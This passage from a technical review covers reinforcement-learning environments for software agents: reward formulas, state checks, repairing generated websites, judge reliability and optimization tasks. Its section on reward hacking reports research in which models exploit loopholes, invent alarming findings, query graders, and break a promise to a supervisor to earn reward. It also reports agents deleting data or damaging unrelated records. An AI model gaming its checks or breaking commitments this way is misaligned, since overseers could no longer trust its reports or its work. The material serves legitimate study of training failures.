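Relative scoring can also produce behavior that nobody specified. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained an agent with a close variant of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way but clips the probability ratio for whole rollouts. During training, the agent began to put several actions into one turn, such as clicking File, Export and PDF. Actions per turn rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, which shortened rollouts by 33–45% without lowering performance. The researchers attribute this to the limit on turns per task, because attempts that finished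 in time outscored those that ran out of turns.

### When every attempt gets the same score

Suppose the burger check is yes-or-no and all four attempts fail. Every reward is 0, equal to the mean, so no attempt has an advantage. The standard deviation is also 0, which would make the formula 0/0. *TRCA* (2026), a method for assigning credit to individual steps, sets the advantage to 0 in such cases. The outcomes then provide no basis for favoring one rollout over another, even if the rollouts differed a great deal. The same is true when all four attempts succeed.

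Attempts in a group often all get the same result when a task is very hard or very easy. If an agent succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At a 95% success rate, all eight will succeed just as often. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in this kind of training, recommends tracking the share of uniform groups from the first step, since learning can stop while other measurements look normal. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), that share tended to rise as phone agents were trained.

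DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and draws new tasks to replace them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO does so only after the rollouts have finished, which wastes the compute used to generate them. The waste is considerable for agents that take dozens of steps per attempt.

Progress rewards can make use of some of these groups. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, analyse a reward R = O + βΦ, where O is the yes-or-no outcome, Φ measures progress and β is a weight. Its variance within a group is

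Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, O is constant, so the first and last terms are 0 and the agent can learn only from differences in progress. Suppose one of four failed attempts puts a burger with onions in the cart and the others leave it empty. The repaired formula gives rewards of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 and advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The agent now learns to find the burger, which it must do before it can remove the onions. If no attempt gets as far as the burger, the rewards are still all equal and the agent learns nothing from the group.

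Progress rewards carry a risk because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If the best of those four attempts had been a perfect order, with a reward of 1, its advantage would also have been +1.73, so the half-finished order is reinforced as strongly as a complete success would have been. If sub-goals lead towards a dead end, training will still strongly reinforce them. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents on database tasks, limits the influence of partial credit by giving it only to rollouts that pass none of the tests. One version awards points if the submitted query runs and if the agent has identified the known bugs.

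Zhang and colleagues trained a small web agent in the same environments with and without progress rewards. It succeeded on 58.7% of tasks in held-out synthetic environments with them and 42.6% without them. They used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, so the result supports progress rewards in general but doesn't test them as a remedy for uniform groups in GRPO.

### What the final state leaves out

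An agent can pass a check and still damage something else along the way. If the damage remains at the end, it shows in the database, but a check that covers only the task's own fields will miss it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 cases of damage by three models on one task, which involved a request to change an IT system. In 18 of them, the agent left the request's status alone but altered something else, such as the request's description, the implementation plan or a note on an incident. The environment's own check scored all 18 as successes, but comparing the whole state before and after revealed the damage.

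Developers can't list every possible side effect in advance, as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues, using unrequested items in a shopping cart as an example. It is easier to define the permitted changes and reject all others. Thinkingbox, a set of simulated business tasks described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), lets agents take any route but fails them for creating duplicate records or changing unrelated records. Thirty of its cases also need a written criterion for the agent's final message, because the database wouldn't show, for example, that the agent had told a customer a hotel's confidential classification.

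Even comparing the whole database misses damage that the agent has undone by the end. An agent asked to correct one cell could delete a spreadsheet's contents and retype them, and if it made no mistakes, the result would be identical to that of a careful edit. Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CUA-Gym's rewards can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that recreates the same state. Both earn the full reward, so training reinforces both. In a live application, the destructive habit could lose data if the agent failed halfway.

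To catch this, the training program has to check the agent's actions as well as the outcome. Li and Shi subtract points whenever an action breaks a rule, given the state just before it. They tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents run real commands in isolated containers, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Agents trained only on outcomes committed 3.71 violations per attempt, against 0.66 for agents also trained with the penalty. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the penalty's effect on an agent that usually succeeds remains uncertain.

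The penalised agents took about three times as many productive actions as the others, so they weren't avoiding violations by standing still. But when Li and Shi used a penalty with no reward for the outcome, success fell to zero in every run. Doing nothing was then the safest policy, just as leaving the cart empty was a safe way to avoid onions.

A record of actions can't replace the state check, because an action may fail silently, like a tap on "no onions" that doesn't register. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), two model judges that could read the record missed cases in which an agent's action had left the database unchanged. A verifier that relied on state changes caught those cases but did poorly on most other kinds of fault. The paper's system, Sauron, compares the record with the state, and it also caught the failed actions.

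## Faults in generated environments and what agents learn from them

A state check is only useful if the software around it works. When a mock shop's checkout button does nothing, no agent can place the order, and every attempt counts as a failure however well the agent did. To measure how common such faults are, Zhang and colleagues had a language model generate 500 websites for e-commerce, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government, and examined them before making any repairs. The average site had 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, and people who tried them completed 36.9%.

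### Four kinds of defect

One task in the study is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 and place the order. The pages of the generated shop look plausible one by one, but nobody can complete the purchase. Most of its faults fall into three of the four categories that Zhang and colleagues use:

- **Structural** defects are broken links, unreachable pages and missing navigation. The mouse shop has no working route to the cart.
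- **Consistency** defects are contradictions between pages. The mouse costs $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page, so it meets the price limit on one page and breaks it on the other.
- **Feasibility** defects are missing controls or steps that make a task impossible. The state check looks for an order with the status "placed", but no button on the site ever writes that status.
- **Semantic** defects are values that make no sense where they appear, such as a price of "TBD", a malformed date or leftover placeholder text.

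The shop's "Add to cart" button is also faulty. It changes the visible page but adds nothing to the cart in the database, so an agent that sees only the screen would think the click had worked.

A program tests whether a task is feasible by trying every available action from the task's initial state, then every action from each resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps. The task counts as feasible if any sequence of actions leads to a state that passes the check. But a careless check may be easy to pass without doing the task, so the 48.6%, which excludes impossible tasks, may still include some with bad checks.

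Semantic defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to stop a task. A semantic defect such as placeholder text in a shop doesn't necessarily stop an agent from buying a mouse.

### Finding and repairing the faults

The repair process first converts each generated site into a structured list of its pages, links, database records and tasks. *Markers* in the list identify the controls that should change the database and the fields that each control may read or write. Ordinary code then checks for mechanical faults, such as links without a target, pages that no link reaches and page elements tied to database fields that don't exist.

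Four copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions, look for the faults that such code misses. One checks layout and navigation, another checks content, a third checks that the pages agree with each other, and the fourth checks whether each task can be completed. One copy's finding can prompt another to check again. For example, if a page is missing, the fourth re-examines the tasks that need it.

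The program accepts a reported defect if the verifiers are confident enough or the defect is severe enough. It then decides what to repair first by calculating

score = λ₁ × severity + λ₂ × log(1 + dependents) + λ₃ × scope − λ₄ × cost

Here *dependents* is the number of other defects that depend on this one, *scope* is the number of pages and tasks affected, *cost* is the estimated difficulty of the repair, and the λs are fixed weights. A missing cart page would therefore tend to be repaired before a faulty button on that page. Each repair changes only the parts named in the report, and the program then rechecks the affected page, its neighbours and the tasks involved. In the mouse shop, the program added the cart page and a control for placing the order, used the database price of $24.99 everywhere, and connected "Add to cart" to the cart record.

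Three rounds of repair reduced the average number of defects from 12.4 to 4.2 and raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%. In the end, the average fell to 3.3 defects and 94.8% of tasks were feasible, at an average of 18 minutes per site. The repair loop is supposed to continue until every task has a working route, so it evidently stopped early on some sites.

Methods that used less computation were much less effective. With mechanical checks alone, 53.2% of tasks were feasible, and people's success rate on the resulting sites was 27.2%, lower than on the unrepaired sites. A single GPT-4 verifier looking for all kinds of defect raised feasibility to 70.4%. When Zhang and colleagues limited their system to about as many tokens as the single verifier used, it reached 87.4%, so most of its advantage came from dividing and coordinating the work.

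The same kind of search guided the repairs and produced the final score, which could have inflated the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program that explored actions in a different order, and it found 92.9% of 720 tasks feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and could complete 91.7%. These checks support the improvement in feasibility, though the system's developers did the replays themselves.

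The defect counts are less certain, and the automatic averages of 12.4 and 3.3 may both be too low. When the researchers labelled 80 unrepaired sites by hand, they found 1,286 defects, or about 16 per site. The verifiers detected 87.2% of them.

### What faulty sites do to an agent

The agent in these experiments is very small by current standards, with fewer than 10 million parameters. The smallest model that Awadallah and colleagues trained has 4 billion. The agent reads the page's underlying structure as text and chooses from a list of elements it can click or fill in. Training it on a million steps took about three hours on one graphics processor. The researchers trained it on 350 sites and ran the final test on 75 others, which had different page templates and task conditions.

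They then removed parts of the method one at a time and trained the agent again:

| Version | Feasible tasks | Agent's success on held-out sites |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Without the consistency verifier | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Without validation of database changes | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| Without the semantic verifiers | 80.4% | 44.9% |
| Without progress rewards | 94.8% | 42.6% |
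| Without the feasibility verifier | 75.6% | 38.5% |

Removing the feasibility verifier did the most harm, even though the resulting sites had fewer defects on average (4.9) than those built without the semantic verifiers (6.7). The number of defects is therefore a poor guide to how suitable a site is for training. In a further experiment, researchers put individual types of defect back into repaired sites. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and checks that no state could satisfy lowered the agent's success the most, while many of the common semantic defects had only modest effects.

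This system is unusual in that a language model proposes a change to the database when the agent presses a marked control, while ordinary code handles scrolling, typing and navigation. A program validates each proposal, accepting it only if it stays within the permitted fields and obeys the site's rules. Without that program, the share of updates that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. Almost as many tasks remained feasible, but the agent's success fell by more than ten points. A site can therefore give unreliable rewards along the way even when every task can be completed.

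The size of these effects probably depends on the training algorithm, which here was PPO. Under GRPO with a yes-or-no reward, every attempt at an impossible task would fail, so the agent would learn nothing from such tasks and the computing time would be wasted. A large pretrained model has also learned from other data what a checkout page is for, so it might be less easily misled than a network trained mainly on these sites. The study did not test either possibility.

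### Transfer from the repaired sites

Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents on three outside benchmarks without further training. WebArena contains working imitations of several kinds of website. The researchers used 180 of its tasks, leaving out those that needed private credentials, file uploads or purely visual information. WebShop is a mock shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. MiniWoB++ is the collection of small browser tasks from 2018.

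| Agent | WebArena subset (180 tasks) | WebShop (500 tasks) | MiniWoB++ (560 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of synthetic rollouts | 11.9% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, repaired sites, reward only for completion | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Full method | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 prompted to reason before each action | 15.3% | 38.7% | 47.6% |

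Compared with training on unrepaired sites, repairing the sites and adding progress rewards raised success by 6.2 points on the WebArena subset (about 11 tasks), 14.2 on WebShop and 16.5 on MiniWoB++. The researchers attribute the larger gains on WebShop and MiniWoB++ to those benchmarks being more like the training sites. On the WebArena subset, repair without progress rewards added only 2.3 points, less than the margin of error.

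The transfer gain is unknown because the researchers did not test the network before training. The experiment measures how much better repaired sites are than unrepaired ones, but not how much the agent learned from either kind. The researchers also tested the agent on benchmarks with resettable software, which have few of the complications of live applications.

The full method beat GPT-4 on all three benchmarks, but this is a modest achievement because GPT-4 is an old model and had to use the same text-only list of elements as the small network. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that their method is better in general. The result is of practical interest because the small agent makes no calls to a language model when it runs, which lowers its cost.

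### When a model judge and a state check disagree

Even after the software is repaired, each attempt still needs to be judged reliably. Cao and colleagues' best agent succeeded on 107 tasks (71.81%) in their 149 synthetic test apps according to the model judge, but on only 73 (48.99%) according to the state check.

The judge scored all four agents higher than the code did, by between 19 and 25 points. Because the overestimate varied, it hid a difference between two of the agents. The judge gave the starting model and the agent trained on live apps the same score, 63.76%, although the code recorded 58 successes for the starting model and 66 for the trained agent. A developer relying on the judge would have concluded that live training had made no difference in these apps.

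Cao and colleagues treat the code's verdict as the truth, and people checked attempts only in the live apps, so the difference of 34 tasks is not a measured error rate for the judge. In another comparison in the paper, the two methods disagreed in both directions. The researchers looked up the code's rewards for 1,000 final states that the judge had called successes and 1,000 that it had called failures. Up to a quarter of the supposed successes earned 0.8 or less, while about a quarter of the supposed failures earned more than 0.6. Some of the latter may have been nearly complete attempts, which the judge has to call failures because it can only answer yes or no.

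Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model used to judge partial progress. It gave high scores when the page looked right but a hidden database field was wrong. Their progress measure predicted success much better, and a score of 0.7 meant roughly a 70% chance that the attempt had succeeded. But the comparison favours their measure, because another check of the same hidden state determined whether an attempt succeeded.

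Training can still work when the judge makes errors. When Cao and colleagues used the judge's verdicts as the reward in their synthetic apps, the agent went from passing the state check on 58 of the 149 tasks to passing it on 71. An agent trained from the same starting point on the code's rewards reached 73. Under GRPO, a lenient judge's verdicts can still be a useful reward if the judge usually prefers the better attempt.

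Agents can also learn to exploit a judge's leniency. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to question other models and uncover problematic behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The agent learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the agent raised too many false alarms. Their agent worked through conversation, so the result applies to mock apps only by analogy, but it suggests including some tasks in which the correct action is to change nothing.

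### Why a repeatable check can still be wrong

Cao and colleagues describe their state checks as deterministic, which means that the same final state always gets the same score. This removes random variation from the reward, but a check that contains a mistake will repeat it on every attempt.

Suppose a model judge always passes a correct burger order but also passes, at random, one in five orders with the onions left on. A correct order gets an average reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.2, so over many attempts the agent learns to remove the onions. Now suppose a state check doesn't cover onions at all. Both orders get a reward of 1 every time, so more attempts won't help the agent learn the difference. If each step also carries a small penalty, the wrong order scores slightly higher because it skips the options menu. The burger formula in the previous section has a similarly consistent error,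 since it gives half marks for an empty cart every time.

Real model judges also consistently miss certain errors. The one that missed wrong intermediate stops in the ride-hailing app might miss them on every attempt at that task. Repeated mistakes about the same sort of state matter most for training, whichever kind of check makes them.

Cao and colleagues had the model that wrote each app review its own reward code, then write a browser test that carried out the ideal sequence of actions and checked whether the reward appeared. Only 27.37% of the apps passed on the first attempt. After five attempts, about 194 of the 1,118 apps (17.35%) still failed. The researchers kept the last version of each failed app so that synthetic and live training would cover the same tasks.

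In an app that failed, a button may not work or a perfect attempt may score too low. If the 149 test apps failed at the average rate, about 26 of them had faults like these. Attempts that should have passed but didn't could then account for a good part of the 34-task difference between the judge's results and the code's.

Apps that passed the browser test can also have bad checks, because the test makes a correct attempt but doesn't try a wrong one to see whether the check rejects it. The same model also wrote the app, the reward and the test, so if it misunderstood the task, all three could contain the same error. CUA-Gym separates the builder from the checker to prevent this.

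### Whether agents learn to serve the checker

An agent that leaves the onions on because the check ignores them has learned a bad habit from a faulty check. It might instead learn, more generally, to work out what the check rewards and do that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward hacking*, which is taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn a high reward, from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer.

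Reward hacking and reward seeking can each occur without the other. A simple game-playing program can hack its reward without any concept of reward. A coding agent might notice that it could fake a test result, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. That agent is seeking reward even though it behaves as intended. Its reward seeking would be hard to correct through training, because a reward-seeker and an agent that follows instructions earn the same score as long as the check matches the instruction. The two could behave differently in a live application, where no check exists or where the reward-seeker guesses wrongly about what someone is checking.

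*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closest to the environments discussed here. It trained language models in four games, each built with a loophole. The loopholes involved rules that applied only in certain contexts, measures that stood in for the real goal, access to the reward itself, and models grading their own work. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. This is evidence of reward hacking in artificial environments, but the games don't imitate apps, and exploiting a loophole doesn't by itself show that a model is reasoning about its grader.

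The main evidence on reward-seeking comes from coding, where automatic tests serve as the state check. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They tested whether changing a version's beliefs about its grader would change its behaviour. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. If the prompt had simply stated those preferences, the model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised a test.

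A model might follow the grader's supposed taste only because it infers that users share it. The documents therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants style *f* while users want the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader wants *f*, users don't) − R(users want *f*, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of answers in which the model uses *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of the users. (They report this gap on a log-odds scale, so that styles with very different starting rates are comparable.)

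Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. When the documents set users against leadership or the law, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

In a further test, this one of honesty, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership values honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the opposite. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

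Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but in three of four evaluations a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly.

These findings apply to mock apps only by analogy, since o3's coding tasks are a different kind of environment and the invented documents were a measuring tool. In the evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, early and late versions of o3 opened or queried the grader in up to a third of attempts. An agent with this habit would have a reason to look for the inspection function in CUA-Gym's apps.

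Faulty environments may encourage the habit of favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which learning to hack the reward in the company's production coding environments also increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, reduced the effect but didn't reliably remove it. Both studies used coding tasks, and it is unknown whether a badly written check in a mock shop has similar side effects.

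vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no reward-seeking. This doesn't contradict the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently, but reinforcement learning with automatic checks evidently doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

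### Variety and habits that carry over

Theoretical work offers one explanation of why training might sometimes produce reward-seeking. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, adapt the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, it relates the change to a covariance:

change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, relative fitness)

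In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of fitness. Suppose an agent tries four times to order a burger and succeeds twice. It paid without reviewing its cart in both successes and reviewed the cart in both failures. The covariance between skipping the review and earning the reward is +0.25, so training will make skipping more common, although the check doesn't test for it. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates based on their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. A state check covers only the database, so training can accidentally select for or against an agent's habits of reading, reviewing and asking questions.

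Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should select for reasoning about reward. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

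Suppose a developer is limited to 100,000 training attempts, spread evenly across its mock apps. A trick that works in only one app gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are 100 apps, but only 100 chances if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every app gets 100,000 chances in both cases. Such strategies include reading the whole instruction and looking at the cart before paying, but also finding out what the check tests for. The variety that should help an agent cope with unfamiliar software could therefore also help it become a reward-seeker.

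Which of these strategies training favors should partly depend on the checks. If the checks are accurate, careful work earns as much reward as guessing what the grader rewards, so the extra reasoning about graders gains nothing. Every fault that makes a check differ from the instruction gives the reward-seeker an advantage. The o3 results don't directly test the hypothesis about variety, because they compare earlier and later points in a single run. A direct test would train identical agents on few and many mock apps, with accurate and faulty checks, and then measure whether they follow the instruction or the grader.

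## Experiments with environments whose best answer is known

In most generated environments, the software is written before the check on the agent's work, so the two can disagree. VHD-Play, the system Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, first samples and solves a mathematical problem, then has a language model turn it into a business scenario with tools. The same problem determines how the environment behaves and how each attempt is scored. Because the solver has already found the best possible result, the researchers can also measure how far an agent falls short of it.

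### From a solved problem to a warehouse

One of the training environments is a fictional warehouse in Shenzhen, where the agent restocks servo motors, optical encoders and cooling units for six days. One truck can bring up to six units a day, and sending it costs 37.69 regardless of the load. The warehouse holds at most five units of each product. Unsold stock costs money to store, and every missed sale carries a penalty.

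The agent can see a demand forecast, but the forecast may be wrong, so to learn the true demand it has to call a *probe*, a tool that reveals one product's demand for all six days. For the encoders, the forecast is 1, 5, 2, 5, 1 and 2 units, while the true demand is 2, 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. An agent that stocked five for the second day would have two left over. Small orders are also a mistake. An encoder costs 3.13 and sells for 12.05, so a truck carrying only four of them earns a margin of 35.68, which is less than the truck costs.

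VHD-Play builds such an environment in four steps:

1. **Sample.** A program draws the prices, costs, capacities and demand.
2. **Solve.** Ordinary code computes the best plan. For the warehouse, it finds the best order on the last day for every possible combination of stock (216 of them), uses those results to find the best orders on the day before, and continues back to the first day.
3. **Wrap.** A language model receives the full problem and a passage from a real document, here about hardware. It writes the scenario, the database, the instructions and at least ten tools.
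4. **Replay.** Where possible, a program carries out the best plan in the finished environment and confirms that it earns what the solver calculated.

The replay catches many of the faults that make other generated environments unreliable. For example, if the ordering tool did nothing, the best plan would earn too little and the environment would fail the check. In an audit of 80 environments, no run crashed and none earned more than the supposed optimum. But the replay covers only eight of the eleven *families*, or kinds of problem, and leaves out negotiation, one of the three used for training. It also doesn't test whether the written instructions describe the rules correctly.

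Once a family has a sampler and a solver, each new environment costs one to three cents. Building one doesn't require an especially strong model, since the model that later became the agent built 21 usable environments out of 30 requested before any training. The method needs a problem with a computable solution, so it suits tasks like restocking a warehouse better than tasks like answering an upset customer.

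### Scoring between a default and the optimum

The reward compares the agent's result with two others that the program computed in advance:

r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here u is what the agent earned, u* is the best possible result, and u₀ is the result of a simple default policy. In the warehouse, the default policy follows the forecast and never probes. It earns 22.74, and the optimum is 45.01. An agent that only followed the forecast would get a reward of 0, and one that earned 36 would get (36 − 22.74)/(45.01 − 22.74), or about 0.60.

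The scaling matters because sums of money vary widely between tasks. In one delivery-routing environment, the default loses 117.81 and the optimum earns 36.40, a range about seven times as wide as the warehouse's. Shen and colleagues train with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so without the scaling, routing tasks would have influenced the model far more than warehouse tasks.

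Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 can create more of the uniform groups from which GRPO can't learn, because every attempt that does worse than the default scores 0, however much it lost.

The optimum also assumes full information, which an agent can't always get. In the warehouse, the agent can probe all three products. In other families, it can probe only some of the items, or it must accept or reject each option before seeing the next. Even a perfect agent might average well below 1 in those families, so scores may not be comparable across families.

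### Knowing the numbers and acting on them

Shen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,176 environments from three families (inventory, delivery routing and price negotiation). They then gave it problems from five families in three forms. In the first, the prompt contained the whole problem and the model only had to give an answer. In the second, the model had all the numbers from the start but had to act on them step by step through tools. In the third, it also had to find hidden numbers by probing. It could run Python code in all three.

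| Model | Written out | Interactive, numbers revealed | Interactive, numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.962 | 0.231 | 0.204 |
| After training | 0.992 | 0.875 | 0.815 |

The untrained model could solve the problems almost perfectly as written exercises. Its score fell sharply when it had to carry out a solution one decision at a time, even with the same numbers and Python tool. Hiding the numbers lowered the score by only another 0.027, so about 96% of the total drop came from having to make the decisions one at a time.

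Gathering information may still be hard, because an agent that can't use the numbers loses little when they are hidden. After training, hiding them lowered the score by 0.060, about a third of the remaining gap between the interactive and written scores.

One pair of attempts shows the problem with acting. The task was to choose items in each of seven periods, with one budget covering all seven periods. The untrained and trained versions of the model both probed all eight items and ran code. The untrained version wrote "For each period, find best combination", spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained version made one plan for all seven periods and scored 1.

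In another task, the agent paid to inspect options before claiming one. The untrained and trained models both found the same option, worth 93.29. The untrained model went on to inspect all 14 options at a total cost of 134 and finished with a loss. The trained model stopped after inspecting eight, having spent 27.

These are selected examples, but Shen and colleagues also tested whether the model improved simply because it ran code more often. The trained model ran code in 79% of its attempts, up from 50%. In the eight families where they could measure this effect separately, it accounted for only 0.030 of an average gain of 0.443. The rest came from better results both in attempts that ran code and in attempts that didn't.

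The researchers suggest that training mostly drew out abilities the model already had, because its word-by-word predictions changed little on average. That evidence is weak, since a few changed words during planning could alter a whole attempt. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had the same difficulty, though, scoring 0.999 on the written problems and 0.429 on the interactive ones with hidden numbers.

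A separate inventory simulation in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Deb and Krishnan argue that scoring an agent against the best result possible with full information can't show whether the agent didn't know something or knew it and didn't act on it. They therefore compare the agent with a program that receives the same weekly reports but is also given the exact probabilities behind them. This program scores 1, and a restocking rule that ignores all warning signs scores 0.

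The four models tested detected 84–88% of hidden problems, such as a congested port, typically within a week. Yet their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two did worse than the rule that ignored the signs. Some failures came from ordering too little, and others apparently from paying more for protection than it was worth. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in text-based grid worlds, where models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them.

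### Transfer to other families of problem

Shen and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 new environments from each of eleven families, with the numbers hidden:

| Group | Family | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained families (average +0.56) | Inventory | 0.449 | 0.912 | +0.463 |
| | Delivery routing | 0.148 | 0.866 | +0.718 |
| | Negotiation | 0.047 | 0.555 | +0.509 |
| Unseen optimization (average +0.63) | Knapsack: choosing items under limits | 0.117 | 0.843 | +0.726 |
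| | Linear programming | 0.143 | 0.661 | +0.518 |
| | Quadratic programming | 0.162 | 0.795 | +0.633 |
| Different kind of decision (average +0.24) | Stopping: take an option or pass for good | 0.350 | 0.767 | +0.417 |
| | Search: pay to inspect, then claim one | 0.310 | 0.376 | +0.066 |
| Limited probing (average +0.16) | Facility location | 0.390 | 0.646 | +0.256 |
| | Scheduling jobs | 0.522 | 0.607 | +0.085 |
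| | Scheduling jobs with due dates | 0.390 | 0.537 | +0.147 |

The unseen optimization families gained more than the trained ones, mainly because they started lower. As a share of the possible improvement, the average gain was about 74% for the trained families and 73% for the unseen ones.

The new kind of mathematics made surprisingly little difference, but these families have a lot in common. In all three unseen families, the agent probes hidden values and then divides one budget over several periods. The same pipeline built every environment, with similar tools for looking things up, probing, committing and moving to the next period. The model therefore had to apply its new habits to different problems, but in similar software.

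Gains were smaller where those habits were less useful. In facility location, the agent decides which sites to open in each period, and one period doesn't affect the next, so planning across periods can't help. Some of the shortfall may also be unavoidable, because the optimum is calculated as if the agent had probed everything, which it can't do. The averages also combine very different gains. Stopping problems improved by 0.417 but search problems by only 0.066, even though the model did so well in the selected search example.

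All these results come from one training run and one evaluation seed. The largest gains are too big to be explained by which 100 environments the researchers happened to test, but a second training run might produce a different ranking of the families.

The researchers also made the knapsack problem larger and trained a separate copy of the model at each of four sizes. With 6 items and 5 periods, training raised the score from 0.432 to 0.843. With 11 items and 11 periods, it raised the score from 0.085 to 0.946. The gain was larger on the bigger problem, but about three quarters of the difference came from the untrained model doing worse there. The pipeline can evidently produce harder tasks that a model can still learn from, but the researchers didn't test whether a model trained on small problems can handle large ones.

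### Function calls, travel plans and a simulated shop

The researchers also used three benchmarks from outside the pipeline. The first was the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. They used the ten BFCL task groups that involve memory, web search, several turns, or deciding whether a function applies. The average score rose from 61.25 to 64.08, a gain of 2.84 points before rounding. Eight groups improved and two stayed the same.

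The largest gain, 6.25 points, was in the relevance group. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, that group has only 16 tasks, so the gain equals one more correct answer. Without it, the average gain would be about 2.5 points. The gains of 5.5 and 6 points in two of the multi-turn groups are more reliable, since each group has 200 tasks.

The second benchmark was TravelBench, which Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*. They collected 1,100 real requests from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Agents receive stored replies from real travel tools, or simulated replies when no stored one fits, and a model judge grades most of the results. Shen and colleagues used only 20 tasks, in English. Plan quality rose from 0.700 to 0.794, but two plans improving from 0 to 1 would be enough to produce that gain.

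The largest improvement came in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a year of running online shops. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and must buy stock from suppliers, set prices, ship orders and avoid running out of cash. Over five runs, the untrained model went bankrupt once and ended with an average of ¥54,294, a loss of about ¥46,000. The trained model finished every run and averaged ¥182,844, a profit of about ¥83,000. Completed runs took 1,359 turns on average, compared with about 60 in the generated environments, so the improvement carried over to much longer tasks.

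The trained model also beat Qwen3.7-Max's average of ¥165,224, but this is weak evidence that it performs better, because Qwen3.7-Max's five results ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that five runs is a small sample.

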